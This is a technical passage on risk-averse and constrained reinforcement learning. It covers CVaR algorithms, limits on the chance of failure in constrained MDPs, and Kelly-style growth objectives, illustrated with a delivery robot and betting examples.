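In 2015, Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed that the agent could track a risk level instead of its accumulated rewards. A risk level lies between 0 and 1, whereas accumulated rewards can cover a huge range. Many later algorithms used this approach. But *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proved that it can give the wrong answer no matter how finely the algorithm divides the risk levels.

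The approach starts from a correct formula for evaluating a fixed policy, in which the CVaR of the whole return is a weighted average of the CVaRs that follow each possible event. The weights make this average as low as possible within the 1/α cap. An event with more weight also gets a higher risk level, because a larger share of the runs that follow it belongs to the worst fraction.

The mistake appears when the agent chooses its policy. In the counterexample, α is 50% and the agent starts in one of two equally likely states. In the first state, it can take 0 points for certain or gamble, losing 50 points with probability 0.4 and winning 100 with probability 0.6. In the second, it receives 10 points. The worst half of runs has a mean of 0 if the agent takes the certain 0 and −14 if it gambles, so the best CVaR is 0, but the algorithm outputs 4.

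The algorithm gets this result by letting the agent choose its action after the weights are known. The certain 0 is better when the first state's weight is below 0.6, and the gamble is better when it is above. The least favorable weight is then 0.6, where both actions are worth 0 in the first state, and the average is 0.6 · 0 + 0.4 · 10 = 4. A real agent has to choose its action for the first state before the worst weight is determined, and that weight depends on the choice. It is 1 for the certain 0 and 0.4 for the gamble.

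Hau and colleagues showed that the corresponding shortcut for EVaR can fail even when the policy is fixed, but that a similar shortcut for VaR works. This failure does not affect methods that track accumulated rewards.

Godbout and Durand traced the failure to policies whose actions depend on the risk level. The algorithm predicts a risk level for each later state and chooses actions to match. But the runs that turn out worst under those actions may imply different risk levels, at which the policy would have acted differently. In an example with three actions, the algorithm assumes a risk level of 0.5 in a certain state and takes the corresponding action. All the worst runs then pass through this state, which implies a risk level of 1 and therefore a different action. No assignment of risk levels is consistent with both the policy's actions and the worst runs. When such a conflict occurs,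 the algorithm overestimates the policy's CVaR, so a search for the highest estimated CVaR can favor policies that are less safe than they appear.

They also proved that no single policy based on the state and risk level can be optimal for every starting level α. In the same example, starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to a level of 0.5 in one state, but each requires a different action there. Godbout and Durand therefore recommend training a separate policy for each desired level. Muni and colleagues can cover all levels at once because their agent tracks the remaining target, which can differ even when the risk levels are the same.

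### Learning from the worst runs

For large problems, researchers often use policy gradients, which adjust a policy's parameters to make actions that led to good results more likely. The standard policy-gradient method for CVaR collects a batch of N runs, keeps the αN worst and discards the rest. At α = 5%, a batch of 400 runs leaves only 20 to learn from. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) finds the same loss of data when CVaR is used as a constraint.

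The method can also discard the runs that the agent needs to learn from. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) calls this "blindness to success". In the paper's Guarded Maze, reaching the goal earns 16 points and each step loses one point, up to 32 in total. The short path passes through a zone where, 20% of the time, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The long path avoids the guard and has the highest CVaR at α = 5%. During training, the agent took the long path in up to half of the runs in a batch, but none of these runs was ever among the worst 5%, so the agent never learned that the long path was good.

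Usually, none of the worst runs reached the guard or the goal, so they all scored exactly −32. The method weights each run by how far its score falls below the α-quantile of the batch, so when the worst runs are all equal, the weights are zero and the policy stops changing. The same saturation makes a 10% chance of ruin indistinguishable from a 90% chance, but here it can occur even when a safe policy exists. A robot that falls over in most of its early runs could get stuck in the same way.

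A larger batch doesn't solve this. Greenberg and colleagues proved that if a fraction β of runs share the same worst return, and β is greater than α, the chance of escaping within n updates is at most

n · exp(−2N(β − α)²)

With α = 5%, β = 25% and 400 runs per batch, this chance is below one in ten million even after a million updates.

Their remedy, CeSoR, has two parts. It starts with α = 100% and gradually lowers it to the desired level over the first 80% of training, so that the agent begins by learning from successful runs. It also makes dangerous conditions more common during training, for instance by putting the guard in the maze more often, and corrects for this when it calculates the update. In the maze, the agent learned the long path only when both parts were used. With only the gradual change in α, it learned the short path, and with only the more dangerous conditions, it still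 failed to learn from successful runs.

In a driving game, the agent had to follow an erratic car that occasionally braked hard. With α = 1%, CeSoR reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the other methods and avoided the rare accidents that a risk-neutral agent had. The standard CVaR method did worse than the risk-neutral agent even on CVaR, the measure it optimizes. CeSoR requires some control over the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator but may be impossible elsewhere.

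Mead and colleagues keep every run instead and cap its return. They prove that if the cap equals the VaR of the best CVaR policy, any policy that maximizes the average capped return also maximizes CVaR. This follows from the Rockafellar and Uryasev formula, because minimizing the average shortfall below a target is the same as maximizing the average return capped at that target. The right cap is unknown, so the algorithm estimates it from recent batches and keeps it at or above a chosen minimum.

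They tested the method on a harder version of the Guarded Maze, in which every step deducts a point, with no limit on the total. All six training runs with capped returns learned the long path. The standard CVaR method didn't learn to reach the goal in any of its six runs. A stronger version based on PPO, a policy gradient algorithm, learned the long path twice, the short path once and neither three times.

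They also used a betting game in which the agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. At α = 20%, the standard method learned to bet nothing. Betting nothing would be optimal under nested CVaR, because each bet has a 20% chance of losing, but some policies that do bet have a higher static CVaR over the six bets. Return capping found such policies. Its main weakness is that its results depend on the choice of minimum cap. In the mazes, the agent settled for the short path when the minimum was set to the theoretically correct value, and a lower minimum worked better.

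Luo and Delage combine the CVaR gradient with a second one based on VaR. CVaR is the average of the VaRs at all levels below α, so both gradients serve the same objective. But VaR can be broken down step by step, so the agent can learn from every run, including the successful ones. They compared methods using batches of only 20 runs, of which the standard CVaR method uses two at α = 10%. When training was repeated ten times in another maze, return capping earned high returns but did not always find the safer path, while the combined method found it reliably. In a simulated moon landing, where one side of the landing area had a very noisy reward, only the combined method learned to land almost always on the other side.

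It is still unknown whether the VaR part converges from any starting point, though its weight can fall to zero during training, leaving only the CVaR gradient. In these tests, the researchers created risk mainly by adding random noise to the reward rather than a rare chance of permanent failure, which an agent might never see during training.

Rare failures also make it hard to check a policy after training. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for systems whose random components can be sampled separately. The method uses a small initial sample to find which components contribute most to the uncertainty in the CVaR estimate, then draws more of the remaining samples from those. One version guards against underestimating an important component in the initial sample. With enough data, its variance is at most twice that of the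 best possible allocation. The method needs access to the separate components, so it suits a simulator better than a robot already in use.

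## What does a limit on the chance of failure guarantee?

With CVaR, the level α limits the probability of ruin only under some conditions, and the actual probability can be far lower. A designer who wants at most 5% of delivery robots to be destroyed can instead state that limit directly and let the agent maximize its return within it. The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. It adds a cost c to each step of an MDP, and a limit d on the expected total cost:

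maximize E[Σ γ^t · rₜ] subject to E[Σ γ^t · cₜ] ≤ d

A policy that meets the limit is called feasible. The cost can represent fuel, wear or anything else the designer wants to limit. Geibel and Wysotzki's signal represents ruin by charging a cost of 1 on entering the failure state. If the cost isn't discounted, its expected total is the lifetime probability of ruin, so d = 0.05 limits the chance of ever being destroyed to 5%. But the usual definition of a CMDP discounts the cost, which changes what the limit means.

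### Finding the best policy within the limit

Suppose the robot has a discount factor of 0.9 and a discounted cost limit of 0.05. When a problem is small and the agent knows the transition probabilities, it can find the best policy by linear programming. The unknowns are how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. For the robot, these are the discounted expected numbers of direct trips, x_D, and safe trips, x_S. They must satisfy

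x_D + x_S = 1 + 0.9 · (0.99 · x_D + x_S)

because every trip is either the first one or follows a trip that the robot survived. The return is 89.1 · x_D + 80 · x_S and the cost is 0.01 · x_D. The limit allows x_D = 5, the equation then gives x_S ≈ 4.55, and the return is 809.5 points. The robot achieves this by taking the direct route on a random 52% of trips.

Altman proved that a finite CMDP has an optimal policy that doesn't change over time, though the policy may have to choose actions at random (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*). An ordinary MDP never requires random choices. With a single limit and the same discount factor for rewards and costs, the agent needs to randomize in at most one state.

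The Lagrangian method also works when the agent has to learn from experience. It puts a price λ on each unit of cost and repeats three steps:

1. Find the policy that maximizes the expected return with rewards r − λc, as in an ordinary MDP.
2. Measure that policy's expected cost.
3. Raise λ if the cost is above the limit, and lower it (but not below zero) if the cost is below the limit. The change is proportional to the difference.

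For the robot, λ is the failure penalty. When λ is below 190 points, the robot always takes the direct route, its discounted cost is 0.092, and λ rises. When λ is above 190, the robot always takes the safe route, its discounted cost is 0, and λ falls. λ settles near 190, but the policy keeps switching between the two routes. The discounted cost is 0.05 only on average over many rounds, with the robot taking the direct route in 0.05/0.092, or 54.5%, of them. A designer who stops training at a random moment therefore has a 54.5% chance of getting a robot that always takes the direct route.

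*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for neural networks, CPO, that aims to stay near the limit throughout training. The agent runs its current policy and estimates how much each action would add to the return and to the cost, compared with the policy's average. It then looks for the new policy with the largest estimated gain in return among those that are close to the old policy and have a predicted cost within the limit. The new policy must be close to the old one because the predictions use the states that the old policy visited. If no nearby policy meets the limit, the agent can make a recovery update that only reduces the cost, as in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024).

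Achiam and colleagues prove that the true cost after an update is at most

d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

where δ is the largest average difference allowed between the old and new policies, and ε is the largest expected change in cost from following the new policy for one step. For the robot's 52% policy, ε is at most 0.005. With δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.114, which is higher than the cost of always going direct, so here it rules out nothing. At γ = 0.99, the excess over the limit would be about 110 times as large for the same ε.

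### What a discounted limit promises

The robot's 52% policy is optimal and meets the limit, but it has a constant hazard of about 0.52% per trip, so the robot is certain to be destroyed eventually. Other policies have exactly the same return and discounted cost:

| Policy | Return | Discounted cost | Lifetime ruin probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go direct on a random 52% of trips | 809.5 | 0.05 | 100% |
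| Choose once at the start: direct forever with probability 54.5%, otherwise safe forever | 809.5 | 0.05 | 54.5% |
| Go direct six times, a seventh time with probability 83%, then always safe | 809.5 | 0.05 | 6.6% |

The returns are equal because a penalty of 190 makes the two routes equally good on every trip. Every policy therefore earns 800 points plus 190 times its discounted cost. An algorithm that compares policies only by return and discounted cost has no basis for preferring the last one. Altman's result favors the first, since it allows algorithms to restrict their search to policies that don't change over time. Any such policy that sometimes takes the direct route is certain to end in ruin.

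A discounted limit bounds the chance of failure over a period of random length. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) treats the discount factor as the probability that a run continues for another step. A limit of 0.05 at γ = 0.9 then means that the robot has at least a 95% chance of surviving a contract that has a 10% chance of ending after each trip. Such a contract lasts ten trips on average. If the robot follows the 52% policy for 100 trips, it has a 41% chance of being destroyed.

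The same numerical limit can also mean different things in different papers. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) notes that many tasks limit the undiscounted total cost per episode, although the theory uses discounted totals, and that the limit and the cost must be on the same scale. *TRC* (2023) writes the discounted limit as d/(1 − γ), where d is the allowed cost per step. With d = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, this limit would be 0.5, more than five times the discounted cost the robot incurs by always going direct.

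A designer can also give the cost its own discount factor, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* does. If the discount factor is 0.999 for costs and still 0.9 for rewards, the best policy is to go direct on the first five trips, and on the sixth with a small probability, then always take the safe route. If the algorithm considers only policies that stay the same over time, it instead goes direct on about 0.5% of trips. The robot then lasts about 19,000 trips on average, compared with 191 under the 52% policy, but it is still certain to be destroyed eventually.

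### Spending a lifetime limit

With an undiscounted lifetime limit of 5%, the robot can make five direct trips, which carry a total risk of 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. A sixth would raise the risk to 5.9%. At γ = 0.9, the robot gets its highest return, 807.6 points, by making these trips first. That is less than 2 points below the return under the discounted limit, and the lifetime probability of ruin falls from as much as 100% to 4.9%.

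An algorithm that considers only unchanging policies would miss this plan and always take the safe route. Geibel and Wysotzki accept this restriction because it makes the agent more predictable. Their algorithm first finds the policy with the lowest risk, which shows whether any policy can meet the limit. It then gradually increases the weight on the return until the risk from some starting state exceeds the limit. Learning may not converge when rewards are discounted and risk is not, so they suggest learning with a discounted risk and using the undiscounted risk to decide when to stop.

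The five-trip plan fails if the robot later makes a new plan with a fresh 5% limit. Each time it survived five direct trips, it would allow itself five more, until it was destroyed. Each plan correctly estimates the risk ahead, but the robot is more likely than not to be destroyed within 14 plans. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that plans a few steps ahead at a time, and gives a bound on the total risk that grows in proportion to the number of planning periods. At 5% per period, this bound reaches 100% after 20 periods, when the robot's actual chance of having been destroyed is 64%.

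To avoid this, the agent has to carry its remaining risk budget from one step to the next. If it has a limit Δ and survives a step with hazard h, its new limit is

(Δ − h)/(1 − h)

Suppose 100 robots set out with a 5% limit on the chance of failure, and one is destroyed on the first direct trip. Only 4 of the other 99 may be lost later, so the limit for each survivor is now 4/99, or 4.04%. Over the next four direct trips, it falls to 3.07%, 2.09%, 1.10% and then 0.10%, which is too low to allow a sixth direct trip.

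In an example from *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020), an agent whose chance of failure is limited to 60% takes an action that has a 50% chance of destroying it. If it survives, its chance of failure from then on can be at most 20%, because 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.6. When an action can lead to several states, the paper's algorithm estimates how much risk each state requires and updates the limit once the agent knows which state it has reached. Using a learned predictor for some of these estimates lets the method handle millions of states but removes the formal guarantee.

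Other methods track the cost incurred so far. *Saute RL* (2022) includes the remaining cost budget in the state, so the policy can depend on it. This works for fuel, which an agent uses up gradually. But if ruin has a cost of 1, a robot that has survived 50 direct trips has incurred no cost, so its budget is unchanged.

The designer can fix this by adding the hazard of each trip to a running total, whether or not the trip destroys the robot. Each direct trip then adds 0.01, so a limit of 0.05 allows five. The expected total still equals the ruin probability, so if no run's total can exceed 0.05, the ruin probability is at most 5%. The designer has to know the hazard, or at least an upper bound on it.

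*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) applies a similar early penalty to simulated cars, based on how close they come to other vehicles. Before each action, a safety controller divides the remaining penalty budget by the number of steps left and replaces any action whose estimated penalty exceeds this share. In dense or fast-changing traffic, it lowers the limit further. If the delivery robot used the basic rule with a budget of 0.05 for 100 trips, its share would start at 0.0005 and grow with each safe trip, so it would take the safe route 95 times and then the direct route five times. The guarantee holds only if the penalty estimates are accurate and every situation offers an action within the limit.

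### Limits on averages, probabilities and single runs

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares several kinds of limit. The table includes the main ones, along with a limit on CVaR.

| What is limited | What this means for one run | When no policy can meet the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | The run can have any cost, as long as the average over runs is low enough | Every policy's average cost is too high |
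| Chance of failure | The run fails with at most the stated probability | Every policy has a higher ruin probability |
| CVaR of the total cost | The run can exceed the limit, but the worst fraction α of runs must meet it on average | Every policy's worst runs cost too much on average |
| Expected cost at each step | The risk at any one step is limited, but not the total | At some step, every policy's risk is too high |
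| Total cost of every run ("almost surely") | The run stays within the limit with probability 1 | Every policy has some chance of exceeding it |

A limit on expected cost can allow rare disasters. If 99 runs cause no damage and one causes 100 units, the average is only 1 unit per run. A limit on the chance of failure avoids this problem. It is equivalent to a limit on expected cost when ruin has a cost of 1, all other outcomes have a cost of 0, and costs are not discounted.

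If failure costs 1 and any other outcome costs 0, a CVaR limit is a stricter limit on the chance of failure. When the ruin probability p is below α, failures make up a share p/α of the worst fraction α of runs, so the CVaR of the cost is p/α. Keeping it below 0.5 at α = 5% means keeping p below 2.5%. CVaR is more useful for damage that varies in size, because it also depends on how bad the worst runs are.

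A limit on the risk at each step may still let failure become certain over time. If the robot is allowed a 1% chance of failing on each trip, it can take the direct route every time. Wachi and colleagues also describe limits that change over time. If the allowed risk starts at 1% and halves after each trip, the total chance of failure can't exceed 2%.

An almost-sure limit is the strictest, but discounting can undermine it too. At γ = 0.9, destruction on the 30th trip has a discounted cost of 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047. The robot can therefore take the safe route 29 times and the direct route from then on, so that every run ends in destruction but stays below a limit of 0.05 on the discounted cost. Without discounting, any almost-sure limit below 1 requires the ruin probability to be zero. *Saute RL* enforces such limits by making the cost infinite once the budget runs out. In practice, it replaces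 infinity with a large number, which makes it similar to a fixed failure penalty.

In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) also aim for safety at every step instead of on average. Their agent learns how safe its own policy is and uses this to cap the value it assigns to future reward. In theory, its final policy never leaves the set of viable states. In tests with neural networks, which only approximate these values, the agent committed almost no violations.

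If the starting state isn't viable, no agent can meet an almost-sure limit on ruin. Suppose the robot's safer route has a hazard of 0.1% instead of none. Ruin is then certain under every policy, so the robot can't meet any lifetime limit below 100%. It can meet a 5% limit over a contract of up to 51 trips. It can also easily meet a discounted limit of 0.05 at γ = 0.9, because always taking the safer route gives a discounted risk of only about 0.01, but ruin is still certain. When no policy is feasible, Brázdil and colleagues have the agent minimize its risk and then choose the highest return among the safest policies. That helps if some policies are safer than others, but not if every policy has a lifetime ruin probability of 100%.

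In the 60% bet, even an almost-sure limit on ruin provides little protection. The agent can meet the limit the same way it avoids a failure penalty, by holding back a tiny part of its wealth and staking the rest.

### Converting cumulative limits into probabilities

Many learning algorithms can handle only a limit on total cost, so researchers have worked out when such a limit also controls the chance of failure. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the probability of ever visiting an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. Limiting that expected number therefore limits the probability, but it can be far too strict. Suppose a robot has a contract for 100 trips, and if it is destroyed, it incurs a cost of 1 for each trip it fails to complete. A single direct trip at the start, with a 1% chance of destroying the robot, then has an expected cost of 1, which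 is 20 times a limit of 0.05.

Discounting weakens the result. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) shows that, for any chosen risk level, a discounted limit is a safe substitute for a limit on the chance of a violation if γ is high enough and the horizon is short enough. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how large the error can be. They divide the allowed chance of failure δ equally among steps 0 to T, so that the discounted number of unsafe steps may be at most

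δ/(T + 1) · (1 + γ + … + γ^T)

An unsafe step at time T counts as only γ^T, so the expected number of unsafe steps can be up to 1/γ^T times the discounted number. The chance of failure is therefore at most δκ, where κ is the average of 1/γ^k for k from 0 to T. The excess over δ is at most

δT(1 − γ)/(2γ^T)

The table gives the highest chance of failure that this bound allows when the designer aims for 5%.

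| Discount factor | T = 10 | T = 100 | T = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.9% | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| 0.99 | 5.3% | 8.6% | No guarantee |
| 0.999 | 5.0% | 5.3% | 6.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The designer can restore the 5% guarantee by dividing the cost limit by κ. At γ = 0.99, this makes the limit about 1.7 times as strict for T = 100 and about 30 times as strict for T = 500.

Mestres and colleagues trained a humanoid robot in 10-second episodes of 500 decisions each. Limiting the chance of failure directly tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal was sparse, so they used a smoothed version of the cumulative cost instead. They acknowledge that the experiments didn't meet some of the theory's assumptions, and that the robots were safer in practice than the guarantees require. The guarantee covers only one episode. If a robot ran such episodes back to back with a 5%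 chance of failure in each, it would probably fail within two and a half minutes.

*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) limits the probability that a run's discounted cost exceeds a budget. The state includes the remaining budget, so the agent can calculate this probability backward from the end, much as with the Bellman equation. To be safe, the method rounds each cost up and the starting budget down. It also assumes the worst transition probabilities consistent with the data, including possible next states the agent has never seen. If it can't certify any policy, it reports that the problem is unresolved. Because later costs are discounted, a late failure can still fit within the budget, so the designer has to set the budget low enough that every failure that matters exceeds it.

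In the worst case, the method needs a number of samples of the order of

SA · [ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ]

ignoring logarithmic factors, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Here ε is the allowed loss of return, and ρ is the margin by which the policy used for comparison stays below the allowed chance of a violation. Lu and Yi prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. The first term is the same as for an ordinary MDP. The second grows more slowly with the horizon, but it becomes large when the allowed chance is small, since ρ can't be larger than that chance. For a limit of 0.1% at γ = 0.9, the second term is at least 10 million samples per state and action, before constant factors. The method also assumes a simulator that can sample any action in any state, and a planner that can solve the resulting optimization problem, which may itself take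 too long to compute.

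## Does maximizing the long-run growth rate avoid ruin?

In the 60% bet, an agent can avoid a failure penalty or satisfy an almost-sure limit on ruin by holding back one cent and staking the rest. Growth-rate objectives close this loophole by measuring wealth on a logarithmic scale. A fall from two cents to one then counts as much as a fall from $1,000 to $500, so losing nearly everything greatly reduces the objective, and losing everything reduces it to negative infinity.

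### The Kelly stake

An agent that always stakes a fraction f of its wealth multiplies that wealth by 1 + f after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. If it wins w of its first n bets, the average change in the logarithm of its wealth is

(1/n) · log(Wₙ/W₀) = (w/n) · log(1 + f) + (1 − w/n) · log(1 − f)

The share of wins, w/n, approaches 0.6 with probability 1 as the agent keeps playing. The long-run growth rate is therefore

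g(f) = 0.6 · log(1 + f) + 0.4 · log(1 − f)

The derivative of the growth rate, 0.6/(1 + f) − 0.4/(1 − f), is zero at f = 0.2. This is the Kelly stake, which for any favorable even-money bet equals the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. At a 20% stake, the growth rate is about 0.020 per bet, so wealth typically doubles every 34 bets. The table compares this stake with others for an agent that starts with $1.

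| Stake | Growth rate per bet | Median wealth after 100 bets | Mean wealth after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.015 | $4.50 | $7.24 |
| 20% | 0.020 | $7.49 | $50.50 |
| 30% | 0.015 | $4.37 | $339 |
| 40% | −0.002 | $0.78 | $2,200 |
| 50% | −0.034 | $0.03 | $13,781 |
| 100% | Minus infinity | $0 | $83 million |

*The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (Thorp, 2006) explains that if the growth rate is positive, a gambler's wealth eventually passes any limit and stays above it, with probability 1. If the growth rate is negative, wealth shrinks toward zero with probability 1. Thorp counts this decline as ruin, because a gambler who always holds something back never reaches exactly zero. In the 60% bet, the growth rate turns negative when the stake exceeds about 39% of wealth.

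A reinforcement learning agent can pursue growth with standard algorithms if its reward is the change in log wealth. These rewards add up to the logarithm of the ratio of final to initial wealth. The agent's stake today changes how much it will have tomorrow, but not the growth rate it can achieve from then on. The best stake is therefore 20% for every horizon and every discount factor above zero, whereas an agent that maximizes expected wealth stakes everything.

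### How much wealth a gamble requires

Often an agent can't choose the size of a bet, only whether to accept it. Foster and Hart (2009), in *An Operational Measure of Riskiness*, define a critical level of wealth for each gamble, below which accepting it is risky. For a gamble with a random gain or loss X, the critical wealth R solves

E[log(1 + X/R)] = 0

so R is the wealth at which accepting the gamble has an expected log growth of exactly zero. For an even chance of winning $120 or losing $100, the equation becomes (1 + 120/R)(1 − 100/R) = 1, and R is $600. An agent with $600 gains 20% or loses a sixth, and one win and one loss together leave it where it started. An agent with $300 gains 40% or loses a third, so a win and a loss together cost it about 7% of its wealth.

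Foster and Hart consider agents that face an unknown sequence of favorable gambles and accept each one only if their wealth is above some threshold for that gamble. They prove that this rule guarantees the agent avoids bankruptcy if and only if every threshold is at least R. The agent needs to know the possible outcomes of the current gamble and their probabilities, but not which gambles will come later.

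Bankruptcy here means that wealth converges to zero, so an agent can come very close to zero without going bankrupt. In the 60% bet, the critical wealth for a $1 stake is about $2.57, so the rule allows stakes of up to 39%. At that limit, the growth rate is zero, and Thorp notes that wealth then swings between arbitrarily large and arbitrarily small values forever. The agent is not bankrupt by Foster and Hart's definition, but it will have less than a cent at some point. The Kelly stake, which maximizes growth, is more cautious. An agent using it would stake $100 on the first gamble only when it had $1,200, twice the critical wealth.

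The rule can also permit bets that put nearly everything at risk. Hellmann and Riedel (2015) show that the equation for R has no solution for many gambles with a continuous range of outcomes. For many of these, an extended definition sets the critical wealth at the largest possible loss. For example, an agent with $101 may accept a gamble that is equally likely to return any amount between −$100 and $200, and could be left with $1. The rule permits this because losses that large are rare enough that the expected log growth is still positive.

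### Ergodicity transformations

Kelly's derivation assumes the gambler knows how wealth responds to each bet. A learning agent usually doesn't, so researchers have tried to learn the right scale from data. They start from ergodicity. A reward process is ergodic if the average reward over many runs at one time step equals the average over one endless run. Changes in wealth in the 60% bet are not ergodic, because a few very rich agents dominate the average over runs. Changes in log wealth are ergodic at any constant stake below 100%, because each change has the same distribution and doesn't depend on earlier results.

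An ergodicity transformation is a function h that turns accumulated rewards R into a quantity whose changes are ergodic. Baumann and colleagues, building on work in economics by Ole Peters and Alexander Adamou, look for an h that satisfies

h(Rₜ₊₁) − h(Rₜ) = μ + σvₜ

where μ is a constant average change, σ measures the size of the fluctuations and vₜ is random noise. An agent that maximizes the expected change in h(R) then also maximizes its growth along a single run.

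They tested this on the fair-coin bet, in which the agent gains 50% of its stake on heads and loses 40% on tails. It starts with 100 points and chooses what fraction F to stake. The growth rate per toss is

½ · log(1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²)

which is highest at F = 0.25. At that stake wealth typically grows by about 0.6% per toss. At F = 1 it typically shrinks by about 5% per toss, although expected wealth grows by 5%.

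The researchers trained agents with the policy gradient algorithm PPO for 100,000 episodes. They then ran each trained policy 100 times for 1,000 tosses.

| Reward during training | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in log wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in learned transformation | 17,517 | 956,884 |

The agent trained on ordinary rewards typically lost more than 99.999% of its wealth. It did better than an agent that always stakes everything, whose median wealth would be about 10⁻²¹, but its growth rate was still negative. The agent trained on log wealth did much better, with results close to those of a constant 10% stake. It still fell short of the optimum, a constant 25% stake, which has a median wealth of about 49,800. Results varied between training runs, and agents with transformed rewards sometimes got stuck staking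 nothing.

The ordinary agent was trained to maximize the mean, but in this test its mean was also lower than that of the agent trained on log wealth. When Baumann and colleagues ran the same policy a million times instead of 100, its mean rose from 115 to about 48,010, because a sample of 100 runs is unlikely to include the rare fortunes that make up most of the average. The agent encountered a few of these fortunes in its 100,000 training episodes and learned from them to value risky stakes.

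An agent with the most extreme policy, which stakes everything on each of the 1,000 tosses, finishes ahead in about one run in 7,000. But the runs that contribute most to its expected wealth have around 714 heads, and the chance of at least that many is below 1 in 10⁴¹, so no feasible number of test runs would reveal its expected wealth. Designers who average a policy's return over a few hundred runs may therefore be measuring something quite different from what the agent would maximize in theory.

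### Learning the transformation

To learn h from data, Baumann and colleagues use a variance-stabilizing transform, which makes the size of the fluctuations the same at every level of wealth:

h(x) = ∫ du / √v(u)

Here v(u) measures how much the return varies in the next step when the current return is u. To estimate v, the algorithm records a run, plots the logarithm of each squared change against the return at that time, and fits a smooth curve. In the coin toss, the changes are proportional to wealth, so v(u) is proportional to u² and 1/√v(u) is proportional to 1/u. The integral of 1/u is log u, so with enough data the method should recover the logarithm. One run with F = 1 was enough to learn a useful transformation.

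Stabilizing the variance is a weaker condition than making the changes ergodic, because it doesn't make them independent or give them the same average. This transformation also depends only on accumulated reward, but in a more complex task the right one may depend on the agent's state and actions as well.

Baumann and colleagues also tried exponential utility on the coin toss, and in every risk-averse setting the agent learned to bet nothing. They explain that the exponential transformation suits returns that grow logarithmically with time, while returns in this game grow exponentially.

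Exponential utility does not require the agent to refuse this bet. For a risk aversion of β, the best stake is log(1.25)/(0.9β), or about 0.25/β points, however rich the agent is. At β = 0.01 that is about 25 points, the same as the Kelly stake for an agent with 100 points. At β = 1 it is about a quarter of a point, which is hard to distinguish from zero. With β = 1, the exponential term at the starting wealth of 100 points is also only about 10⁻⁴⁴, so the agent would have almost no signal to learn from. The result may therefore reflect the choice of β and the difficulty of learning as well as the shape of the utility function.

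For more complex tasks, the researchers added the transformation to REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient algorithm that updates the policy after each complete run. They changed the physics between training and testing to measure robustness, and repeated each experiment five times. In the cart-pole task, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, they trained it on runs of 100 steps with a pole of length 0.5, then tested it on runs of 200 steps with a pole of length 1. The agent with the transformation came slightly closer to the maximum score of 200 than the standard agent. In the reacher task, a two-part arm must bring its tip to a target. When the researchers lengthened one part from 1 to 1.5, the standard agent scored close to the minimum, while the transformed one still performed well.

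These tests give little evidence about ruin. Only cart-pole has a failure state, and the improvement there was small. The agent earns 1 point at every step until the pole falls, so the squared changes in its return are all equal. By the formula above, the transformation then only rescales the rewards. The improvement may come from another difference in training, or from chance.

### Estimating growth during training

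The learned transformation requires a complete run before each update. Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, avoid this by adding an estimate of the growth rate to the usual objective:

(1 − λ) · E[Σ γ^t · rₜ] + λ · G

where G is the growth rate along a single run and λ, between 0 and 1, sets its weight. They first analyze wealth that compounds at a different rate in each state. If a policy spends a share dᵢ of its time in state i, where wealth has average growth μᵢ and volatility σᵢ, the long-run growth rate is

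Σ dᵢ · (μᵢ − σᵢ²/2)

Subtracting half the variance makes large stakes unattractive, because doubling a stake doubles the average gain but quadruples the variance. When wealth compounds, the geometric mean of the growth factors gives the long-run growth rate.

In most reinforcement learning tasks, rewards can be negative and don't compound, so a true geometric mean isn't available. Sheng and Baumann's algorithm instead adds up the rewards over N steps and takes the Nth root of the total's absolute value, keeping the total's sign. It combines the result with a version of Q-learning that looks N steps ahead.

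Baumann and colleagues report in their later overview that the method learned a winning strategy in the coin toss when all the weight was on the growth term. Sheng and Baumann also tested it on cart-pole and on Lunar Lander, in which the agent must land a spacecraft. In 100 test episodes per setting, the method had a higher median score than ordinary multi-step Q-learning for every nonzero λ they tried in Lunar Lander, and for most values in cart-pole. Mean scores rose too. In Lunar Lander, however, the method used separate windows and the baseline used overlapping ones, so the growth term may not account for the whole difference.

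The modified mean also lacks the feature of the logarithm that protects a gambler, which is that losses weigh more and more heavily as wealth approaches zero. The root instead shrinks large losses as much as large gains. With N = 2, a total of 100 points counts as 10 and a total of −100 as −10. Higher scores in these tasks therefore don't show that the method would make an agent avoid catastrophe.

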